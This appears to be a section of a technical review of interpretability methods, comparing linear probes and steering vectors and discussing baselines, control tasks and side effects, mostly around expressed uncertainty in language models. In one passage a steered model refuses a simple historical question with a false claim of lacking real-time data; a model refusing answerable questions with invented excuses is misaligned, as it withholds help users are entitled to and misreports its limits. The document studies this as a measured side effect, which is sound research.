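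Sadeghi and Becker connect trained probes with the mean difference through a single formula:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary, and vary together, among examples with the same label. I is the identity matrix, and ∝ means "proportional to". Only the direction of w matters, because w is rescaled to length 1. Along an axis on which examples of the same class have variance e, the formula divides the mean difference by e + λ. It therefore shrinks the mean difference most along axes on which examples of the same class vary widely, where it is poor evidence that the classes differ.

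When λ is much larger than the variances, every axis shrinks by about the same factor, so w points along the mean difference. When λ is zero and Σ_W has an inverse, w is the *Fisher discriminant*. No other direction separates the classes better if both are Gaussian with the same covariance. Logistic regression also approaches this discriminant for such classes, given enough data. Ridge regression on a two-valued label gives the same direction as the formula for the same λ.

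For example, suppose the mean difference is (1, 1) and the variance within each class is 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second, with no correlation between them. Dividing each entry by that coordinate's variance gives (1, 1/9), or about (0.99, 0.11) after rescaling to unit length. The discriminant gives the second coordinate only one-ninth the weight of the first, although the class means differ equally on both.

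We measure how well a direction separates the classes by dividing the gap between the class averages along it by the standard deviation within a class. This ratio is 1.05 for the discriminant and 2/√10, or 0.63, for the mean difference. If the classes are normally distributed, AUROC is the standard normal cumulative distribution function evaluated at the ratio divided by √2. The middle row below sets λ to the average of the two variances, an average Sadeghi and Becker call τ.

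| λ | Direction | Cosine with mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (0.99, 0.11) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 5 (equal to τ) | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In this example, the best λ is zero because the variances are known exactly, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a covariance matrix with thousands of rows and columns from 2,944 examples for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment. With so few examples, Σ_W has no inverse, and a moderate λ makes up for the poor estimate.

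Training a probe does not always remove confounds. If obscurity varies widely among the questions in each set, the formula reduces the weight on obscurity. But if nearly all the uncertain questions are obscure and nearly all the certain ones are familiar, obscurity hardly varies within each set, and the probe will weight it heavily as a sign of uncertainty. Using only the most extreme questions makes this more likely.

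### The best probe is usually not the best push

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions along the whole range from discriminant to mean difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model, they built 14 directions for the truthfulness of answers and 14 for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, and used each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector.

Probing performance is measured by AUROC on held-out texts. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-probability gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, a review is cut short and followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect is the change in the odds of eight positive words such as "great" against eight negative ones such as "terrible".

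To compare the directions at equal strength, Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect of each push on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia:

K = average over sentences of Σ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p₁(v)]

The sum is over every possible next token v, where p₀(v) is the token's probability without the push and p₁(v) is its probability with it. K is zero if the push changes none of these probabilities, and it grows as the predictions move apart. They set a small budget for K, equal to the value the mean difference produces at one fixed strength, and compared all 14 directions at that budget. When they read the same curves at budgets from a quarter to four times as large, the strongest steering direction still lay closer to the mean difference than λ = τ in every case.

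Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest for λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a fraction of the mean difference's effect. In the original runs, the texts for probing differed from the prompts for steering, so the researchers repeated the experiment with matched texts.

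| Property | Model | Best probing AUROC | Effect at λ = τ, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.97 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With the original texts, a good sentiment probe looked like a fairly good steering vector. Most of this apparent steering ability disappeared with the same short prompts that the researchers steered. The figure of 1.30 for Gemma shows the opposite pattern, mainly because removing the prompt's opening instruction reduced the mean difference's steering effect on truthfulness to a third. Even in that case, the strongest steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The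 same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all.

It is less clear how far to go toward the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference with the original texts, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in two of the three models. Neither property is expressed uncertainty. For a third property, whether the model can reach a correct answer, the best probe and the best steering direction were less clearly separate.

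### Why reading and pushing differ

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish filters from patterns. A *filter* is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the data, and a *pattern* describes how the signal shows up in the data. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

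One example has two measurement channels and two conditions. The average readings in the two conditions differ by 3 on the first channel and are the same on the second. The best linear classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps to cancel noise in the first. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for both together. Making a recording from one condition look like a recording from the other would require changing only the first channel.

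To turn a filter into its pattern, multiply it by the covariance of the data. In this example the within-class covariance has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (0.42, 0), which points along the first channel only. Sadeghi and Becker apply the same step to the discriminant. The full covariance is Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of examples in one class, and therefore

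(full covariance) × Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ] Δμ.

The bracket is a number, so the pattern that corresponds to the discriminant is the mean difference, up to scale. The discriminant is the best filter for telling the classes apart. Steering adds a vector to an activation, so the mean difference is the natural choice for it, because it is how the classes' activations actually differ.

This argument is about data, and it predicts the effects of steering only if we also assume that the model's output responds to the same shift that separates the two classes. Sadeghi and Becker tested the simplest version of this assumption, in which only the component of a push along the mean difference has any effect. A direction's effect, relative to that of the mean difference, should then equal its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how many times as hard one can push it for the same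 K. Near the probing end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the same K allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard.

For truthfulness at λ = 10τ, the predicted effects were 0.74 in Llama and 0.79 in Qwen, and the measured effects were 0.74 and 0.80. All six predicted curves had roughly the right shape, but they were too low throughout for Gemma and too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen. In those two models, intermediate directions outperformed the mean difference on sentiment by more than predicted, so some of the steering orthogonal to the mean difference must also affect sentiment.

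In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.60, barely better than guessing, yet adding it to the activations made true answers more likely relative to false ones. A direction r that classifies poorly may therefore still work as a steering vector.

Ji and colleagues trained probes to predict expressed uncertainty from layers 5 to 20 on two of their three datasets and from layers 10 to 20 on the third. Their steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B are mean differences from layers 15 to 31. Because the probes and steering vectors use different methods and layer ranges, the probes' accuracy is only weak evidence that the steering vectors capture expressed uncertainty.

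## What a probe's accuracy shows

A good score on held-out questions shows that some linear function of the activations predicts the label on new examples of the same kind. If the label is expressed uncertainty and the activations come from the end of the question, information available before the answer begins predicts how doubtful the answer will sound. The score does not identify that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) points out that a probe detects some property correlated with its label but cannot isolate which one.

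For numerical labels, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the labels).

R² is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average label and 1 for a perfect probe. For labels with a few categories, accuracy depends heavily on how common each label is. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe to tag names in text from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probe was 93.5% accurate, but always guessing the most common label would have been 86.1% accurate. AUROC does not have this problem, because guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of labels.

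### Keeping test questions out of training

Suppose a researcher using Ji and colleagues' data treated each of the ten answers to a question as a separate example, even though they share one activation, and put a random 20% of the answers in the test set. For any test answer, the chance that none of the other nine is in the training set is 0.2⁹, about one in two million. A probe could then score well by memorising questions from the training set. Averaging the ten answers' scores, so that each question is a single example, avoids this. In a design like Miao and Ungar's, where each question appears under 11 framings, all the framings of a question have to be on the same side of the split.

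Questions that are about the same person, or that differ only in a name, cause a milder form of the problem. Ravichander and colleagues split their data so that no word tied to the label appeared in both the training and test sets. The equivalent for trivia questions would be to put all questions about one subject in the same set.

Testing a probe on a different dataset is stricter still. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, 2025) trained probes on 16 datasets to predict whether a model would answer correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on held-out questions from the same dataset ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. On other datasets, most probes did little better than chance, although some worked across different sets of mathematics problems or different sets of factual questions. Cohen et al. conclude that models have several distinct kinds of uncertainty,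 but the results would look much the same if each probe had relied on signs of difficulty specific to its own dataset.

Those accuracies come from the best layer for each dataset, and this selection can inflate a score. With 135 test questions, about half of them positive, the AUROC of an uninformative probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 32 such probes, one per layer, would average about 0.60 if their errors were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller. Researchers can avoid it by using one set of questions to choose the layer and another to compute the reported score.

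### How well simpler predictors do

A probe's score also needs a comparison with predictors that don't use the activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the best score available from a chosen set of simple inputs the *floor*, and the best score available from the full input the *ceiling*. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

U = (R²_probe − R²_floor) / (R²_ceiling − R²_floor).

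Suppose a probe for expressed uncertainty has an R² of 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90. If word counts from the question alone give an R² of 0.40, the probe recovers 0.20 of the 0.50 gap between that baseline and the ceiling, or 40%. If word counts give 0.55, the probe recovers only 14% of the gap.

Garg applied this test to several published probes. Some predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only short sequences of text from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy does not show whether the model represents the attributes internally. By contrast, probes for the truth of statements reached 0.97 when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, while a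 text classifier trained and tested the same way reached only 0.49.

An activation at the last token of a question is computed from the text up to that point, so it cannot contain more information about the label than that text does. A probe can show that the model has put this information into a form that a linear function can extract. The result of comparing a probe with a text classifier therefore depends on how good the classifier is, and it makes sense to try several, from word counts to embeddings from another model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), even a classifier based on weighted word counts assigned questions to levels of cognitive complexity with 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

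Researchers can weaken the text baseline by choosing test questions with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 deceptive queries, probes on Llama-3.1-8B got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text classifiers. A similar test for expressed uncertainty could use obscure-sounding questions that the model answers without hedging and familiar-sounding ones that it hedges on.

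Answer length is another simple predictor to check. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is longer than "Bournemouth", and an explanation of why the model cannot answer is usually longer than either. If length alone predicts the uncertainty scores well, a probe may be predicting how much the model will write. Length is only known after the model answers, so it could not replace the probe in practice, but the comparison would still reveal the confound.

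A probe that looks clearly better than a text baseline may not outperform one based on token probabilities. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on weighted word counts. It was only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to entropy, which scored 0.727, and the 95% interval for this difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. With 135 families of problems, the data could not show whether the probe was better than the entropy predictor.

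One can also run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's own test, which used 300 sentences from film reviews, a sentiment probe performed better than chance on activations from a BERT with random weights. A random network still produces different activations for different words, and words alone reveal a lot about sentiment. Subtracting the random network's score from the trained model's score shows how much training contributed, but not what the probe detects in the trained model.

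### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed because it has memorised its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train a second probe of the same kind on arbitrary labels. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They define

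selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network memorises much better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorises a good deal too. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

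This design needs some adaptation for expressed uncertainty because it relies on words recurring, so that the same word can appear in both training and test data. If every question occurs only once and has its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new questions. The control AUROC will then be about 0.5, and selectivity will add no information beyond the original score. A useful control needs labels tied to something that recurs, such as the type of question.

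*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often than states from later ones. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detect more than position.

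Suppose half the questions ask for birthplaces and half for capital cities, and the model hedges on 80% of the birthplace questions and 20% of the capital questions. If we pair a random hedged question with a random plain one, a probe that detects only the type of question ranks the hedged one higher with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32. Ties count half, so the probe's AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. A control that shuffles the labels within each type leaves this figure unchanged. If a probe trained on the real labels scores 0.85, its selectivity is only 0.05, even though its AUROC is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

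Some researchers dispute the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control is unlike any task in natural language, because the best model for it purely memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations. This measure accounts for the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy, and it requires less tuning of the probe.

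Selectivity helps to rule out memorisation, but a more serious limit for expressed uncertainty is that it cannot separate two correlated properties unless the control holds one of them fixed. A probe that detected a question's obscurity instead of expressed uncertainty could also be highly selective, because obscurity is a real property of questions and not an arbitrary label. High selectivity is therefore not enough to show that the activations encode the target property, although a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it as a sign that they do.

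### Clear clusters from extreme examples

Ji and colleagues base their claim of a linear feature partly on two-dimensional plots, in which they describe the certain and uncertain questions as "clearly linearly separated into two distinct clusters". But the plots include only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions, and leaving out the middle makes almost any correlation look stronger.

Suppose the projection onto a direction and the uncertainty score are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. The direction then accounts for a quarter of the variation in the scores. If we split all the questions at the median score, the projection separates the halves with an AUROC of 0.73. With the same direction, the AUROC rises to 0.84 if we compare only the top and bottom quarters, and to 0.92 for the top and bottom tenths.

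Selecting extremes also affects which axes appear in the plot, since the plot uses the axes along which the selected activations vary most. In the example, keeping only the top and bottom tenths increases the variance along the direction by 56%, which makes the gap between the groups more likely to be visible. The empty space between the clusters may be where the omitted questions would have appeared.

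The plots show that the extremes differ visibly, which would be unlikely if the activations were unrelated to the scores. But the questions the model mostly refuses and those it answers plainly would probably also form two clusters if the model represented only how familiar the subject was. A plot of all the questions, coloured by score, would show whether the activations shift gradually as answers become more doubtful. Ji and colleagues' probes for the numerical score are better suited to testing this.

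### Where stated confidence can be decoded

Kumaran and colleagues compared probes at several positions in the same prompt to Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, and instructions listing ten categories of confidence. It ended with a colon, after which the model named a category. They converted each category to the middle of its range, so that "Highly likely" became 0.85, and trained ridge probes to predict this number on 3,000 trivia questions, using five-fold cross-validation.

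| Position | Decoding stated confidence | Does steering there change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | Weak: R² about 0.2 | No |
| Newline after the answer | Strong: R² about 0.75 | Yes |
| Next token after the newline | Well above the colon before the answer | No |
| First colon in the confidence instructions | Possible | No |
| Final colon, before the rating | Possible, but only from later layers than at the newline | Yes |

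The colon before the answer is the closest match to the position where Ji and colleagues take their activations, but stated confidence is only weakly decodable there. A direction that predicts expressed uncertainty well at that point is therefore probably not the signal Gemma uses to rate its answers, although the two studies used different models.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the newline merely summarises the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They computed six summaries of the log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. The minimum, which reflects the least likely token in the answer, was the best single predictor of stated confidence, with an R² of 0.101. All six together reached 0.100, so the others added nothing to it. The researchers then fitted a probe to the summaries and the activations together and computed

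R²_unique = R²_both − R²_summaries.

At layer 40 of 62, this was 0.38, so the activations at the newline explained a further 38% of the variance in stated confidence, on top of the 10% explained by the token probabilities. The paper's main text describes the 38% as the variance that the activations explain, but the calculation in the appendix shows that it is the gain over the summaries.

The two figures add up to 0.48, well below the table's 0.75 for activations at the same position. A likely reason is that the analyses used different ridge penalties. Kumaran and colleagues fixed the penalty at 1 when they calculated the 38%, but tuned it for the comparison between positions. With only 3,000 trials, too small a penalty can noticeably lower a held-out score. If a penalty of 1 was too small, 38% understates what the activations add.

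The result is good evidence that stated confidence is not just a linear readout of these token probabilities. It does not rule out other simple predictors, such as the wording of the question and answer. One control position was the third token of the question, but the activation there depends only on the text up to that token, so this control cannot replace a classifier that uses the whole question.

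The table also shows that successful decoding at a position does not mean the model uses the information there. A probe can predict stated confidence from the token after the newline and from the colon in the instructions, yet steering the activations at those tokens had no effect on the rating. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones through attention, so information may spread to positions where it has little or no influence on the output. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning first, stated confidence became easier to decode as the reasoning progressed, and was about as decodable at the last reasoning token as at the newline.

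### Decodable information need not be used

Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks keep information their task does not require. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using either ordinary sentence pairs or pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense was no help with the past-tense pairs because it never varied. Guessing the tense of new sentences would give 50% accuracy, but a probe recovered it with 82.8% accuracy from one of the networks trained only on past-tense pairs, and with 82.9% from its counterpart trained on ordinary pairs.

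Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. With random embeddings, probe accuracy on the same type of network fell to 63–64%, but it still didn't depend on whether the task involved tense. In another experiment, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes could detect it well above chance. Probes did worse on networks with smaller internal representations, which suggests that networks with spare capacity are more likely to retain irrelevant details.

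Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers did no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

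| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe for phrase starts was far more accurate than guessing, which would score 59.3%, but deleting the property did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a property can be easy to decode and still be unimportant for a given output.

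Whether a property matters can also depend on the task. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were small, but larger than those from deleting random directions.

A deletion that has no effect is also inconclusive. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the same method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the directions that predicted the correct judgment left the models' performance mostly unaffected, even though they could not do the task without that information. The activations probably contained the information in more than one form, and the procedure removed too little of it.

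## What steering and removal show

Probing shows what one can read from an activation. To test whether a direction affects the answer, researchers have to change the activation and compare the new answer with what the model would otherwise have written. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that comparison.

### Dose-response

In a dose-response test, researchers steer at several strengths and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Ji and colleagues added αr to the activations of every token, at all their chosen layers, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model and on each of their three datasets, average expressed uncertainty rose when α was positive and fell when it was negative, with larger changes at greater steering strengths. The same judge that labelled the extraction data produced these scores, so the result depends on that judge's accuracy.

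Miao and Ungar ran a similar test on stated confidence, which can be measured without a judge. The table shows the average confidence rating, from 0 to 100, at seven steering strengths. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Strength α | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Mistral-7B, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 52.6 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 51.4 | 35.7 | 54.3 |
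| −0.25 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 64.7 | 82.1 | 61.4 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 62.8 |
| 0.75 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 92.5 | 64.1 |

It matters that the effect reverses with the push. A large push in any direction might make a model hesitant or incoherent, but then the opposite push should do much the same. If E(α) is the average rating at strength α, we can split the effect into a part that changes sign with the push and a part that does not:

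signed part = [E(α) − E(−α)] / 2

shared part = [E(α) + E(−α)] / 2 − E(0)

For Llama on MATH at a strength of 0.75, the signed part is 33.8 points and the shared part is 6.7, so general disruption explains little of the change. A single random vector can also have a signed part, but these parts average to zero over many random vectors because r and −r are equally likely.

The vector seems to work better on some kinds of question than on others. Its effect on Qwen is much weaker on TruthfulQA than on MATH. Miao and Ungar suggest that Qwen had less room to move because its ratings started higher, but the ratings started higher on MATH than on TruthfulQA and still moved over five times as far on MATH.

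The steering is also very strong. Miao and Ungar measure α in multiples of the average activation length, so at 0.75 the added vector is 75% as long as an average activation. Kumaran and colleagues shifted stated confidence in Gemma with vectors of 6% and 15% of the activation's length. Steering at 75% may produce activations unlike any the model produces without steering, so the ends of the curves are weak evidence about how it normally rates its confidence.

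A vector that simply favoured larger numbers would produce the same curves. Asking for ratings on a reversed scale, where 0 means certain, would separate the two explanations. Kumaran and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking for categories such as "Highly likely", though their prompt lists a numerical range beside each one. They also built their vectors only from questions the model answered correctly, so a difference in correctness cannot explain the effect.

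An average curve can look smoother than the individual answers behind it. In Ji and colleagues' example about Manhattan's rivers, raising the steering strength α from 0.14 to 0.70 hardly changed the disclaimer, and the model refused to answer only at 1.4. If the model switches from answering to refusing at different strengths for many different questions, the average rises smoothly even though few answers become gradually more doubtful.

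### Random directions

Ji and colleagues compared their feature with random vectors in their experiments on reducing confident errors. They did not push every question equally. When a detector predicted a confident error, they set the strength from the gap between semantic and expressed uncertainty:

α(x) = H(x)/ln 10 − VU(x), kept between 0 and a maximum

H is the semantic entropy and VU is the expressed uncertainty. The question about the 2013 Grand National has an entropy of 1.83, so if the judge found no doubt in the answers, α would be about 0.8. The table below shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Confident errors" is the percentage of all answers that are wrong and express little uncertainty. The last three columns give the average expressed uncertainty of wrong answers.

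| Dataset | Confident errors, unsteered | Random | Feature | Doubt, unsteered | Random | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The random vectors produced 74% of the feature's reduction in confident errors on TriviaQA, 36% on NQ-Open and 40% on PopQA. The feature's direction therefore accounts for only the remaining 1.1, 9.0 and 7.2 points.

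With 1,000 test questions, 1.1 points is 11 questions. Both methods ran on the same questions, so the statistical test depends on n, the number of questions that had a confident error under only one method. Chance alone would give a difference with a standard deviation of about √n, so a difference of 11 is significant at the 5% level only if n is 31 or less. Ji and colleagues do not report n, but steering often rewrites whole answers, so it could easily be larger. The TriviaQA result is therefore weak evidence that the feature reduces confident errors better than a random vector does. The differences on NQ-Open and PopQA would be significant for any possible n, though this calculation leaves out variation between random vectors.

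The uncertainty expressed in incorrect answers is a more direct measure of what the feature should change. Random vectors barely changed it on all three datasets, while the feature raised it by 0.05, 0.17 and 0.12.

It is less clear why random vectors reduced confident errors at all. One possible reason is that the detector selects questions on which the model is probably wrong and its sampled answers disagree, so any disturbance that leads to a new answer will sometimes replace a confident error with something else. Generating new answers to the same questions without adding a vector would show how much of the reduction comes from this selection.

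The random vectors may also have been longer than the feature. Ji and colleagues matched them in α and "value range", which does not guarantee equal length. Suppose the feature has 4,096 entries, a length of 1 and a largest entry of 0.1. A vector with entries drawn uniformly at random between −0.1 and 0.1 would have a length of about 0.1 × √(4,096/3), or 3.7. If they built their random vectors this way, the comparison was a stricter test of the feature than they intended.

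Comparison with one random vector is not enough. A direction no better than random would beat a single random vector half the time, but it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 independent ones.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering vectors with three controls: random vectors of equal length, vectors built the same way but from shuffled labels, and vectors matched by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Shuffling the labels keeps the quirks of the examples but removes the behaviour. Vectors built from the real labels clearly outperformed all three controls in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours tested included refusal and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but not expressed uncertainty.

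A shuffled control would suit Ji and colleagues' data, because their direction may partly separate PopQA from the other datasets. Shuffling the uncertainty scores within each dataset would preserve the number of uncertain questions from each, so the resulting vector would reflect the difference between datasets but not uncertainty. If that vector also made answers sound more uncertain, the original result would be much less convincing.

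### Side effects

Steering a model to express more uncertainty may also make its answers worse. Ji and colleagues report the following percentages, averaged over the three datasets, before and after steering with the feature.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5 → 46.4 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 → 43.4 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 → 34.9 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
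| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.1 → 62.9 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Accuracy fell by only one or two points, and some of that drop may come from a judge that rejects correct answers because they contain hedges. Refusals rose by more, and some of them replaced correct answers. On the Grand National question, the sampled answers that Ji and colleagues print all named Auroras Encore, but the steered reply said that the model could not name the winner because it lacked "real-time data access". The race was run in 2013, so the reason was wrong too, which a count of refusals would not show.

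Miao and Ungar found a larger conflict when the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. The more they shifted the rating, the more accuracy fell. They therefore steer only in a separate run in which the model gives a rating and no solution.

None of these results covers the model's other abilities. To limit damage to them, Raj chooses a layer by its effect on the behaviour, then picks the most effective strength that keeps the drop in scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense within a set limit. He then tests this fixed setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. The figure was 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five.

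The test is strict enough that harmless steering could fail it, because the lower end of a 95% confidence interval has to stay within the budget on all three benchmarks. Passing doesn't rule out damage either, since some settings that met the budget harmed abilities outside those benchmarks. Effects that Raj measured on multiple-choice questions also carried over unevenly to free text, so a shift in the probabilities of "A" and "B" is weak evidence of a change in wording.

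Comparing the side effects of two vectors requires pushes of equal strength, and equal length does not ensure that. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measures how sensitive the output is to a small random push at a given layer:

λ = average of ‖f(h + δε) − f(h)‖ / δ

Here ε is a random vector of length 1, δ is 1% of the activation's length, and f(h) is the list of final scores the model gives to possible next tokens. When λ is high, even a small change to the activation changes the output a lot. On five completion tasks in Gemma-2-2B, such as continuing a sequence of weekdays, steering worked worst at the layers with the highest λ. The rank correlations between λ and steering success ranged from −0.73 to −0.99, although part of this may arise because both change with depth.

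The angle between the steering vector and the activation also matters. Models such as Llama and Gemma rescale an activation before a layer processes it, which largely cancels a vector added along the activation's own direction but not one at right angles to it. Billa, like Sadeghi and Becker, measures disturbance as the change in predictions on unrelated text, which reflects both the layer's sensitivity and the angle. On the sequence task, the steering effect per unit of disturbance was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13, yet a nonlinear probe could already recover the right completion over 90% of the time at layer 5. A layer where steering has no effect may therefore still contain the information in a form that adding a vector does not change.

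### Variation between prompts

An average rise of 0.1 in expressed uncertainty could mean that every answer became slightly more doubtful, or that one answer in ten went from a plain statement to a refusal while the rest stayed the same. Some answers may even have become less doubtful.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this variation for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using questions with two possible answers. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the prompts. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

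Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples in the extraction data pointed more closely in the same direction as their average, and when the two classes were better separated along the mean difference. Miao and Ungar could check the first property because they compute a difference for each question. Ji and colleagues, whose questions are not paired, could still check the second.

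Braun also extracted vectors for the same behaviour with seven prompt designs. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average they steered about equally well. Successful steering therefore does not identify one vector as the model's representation of a behaviour, because quite different vectors can also succeed.

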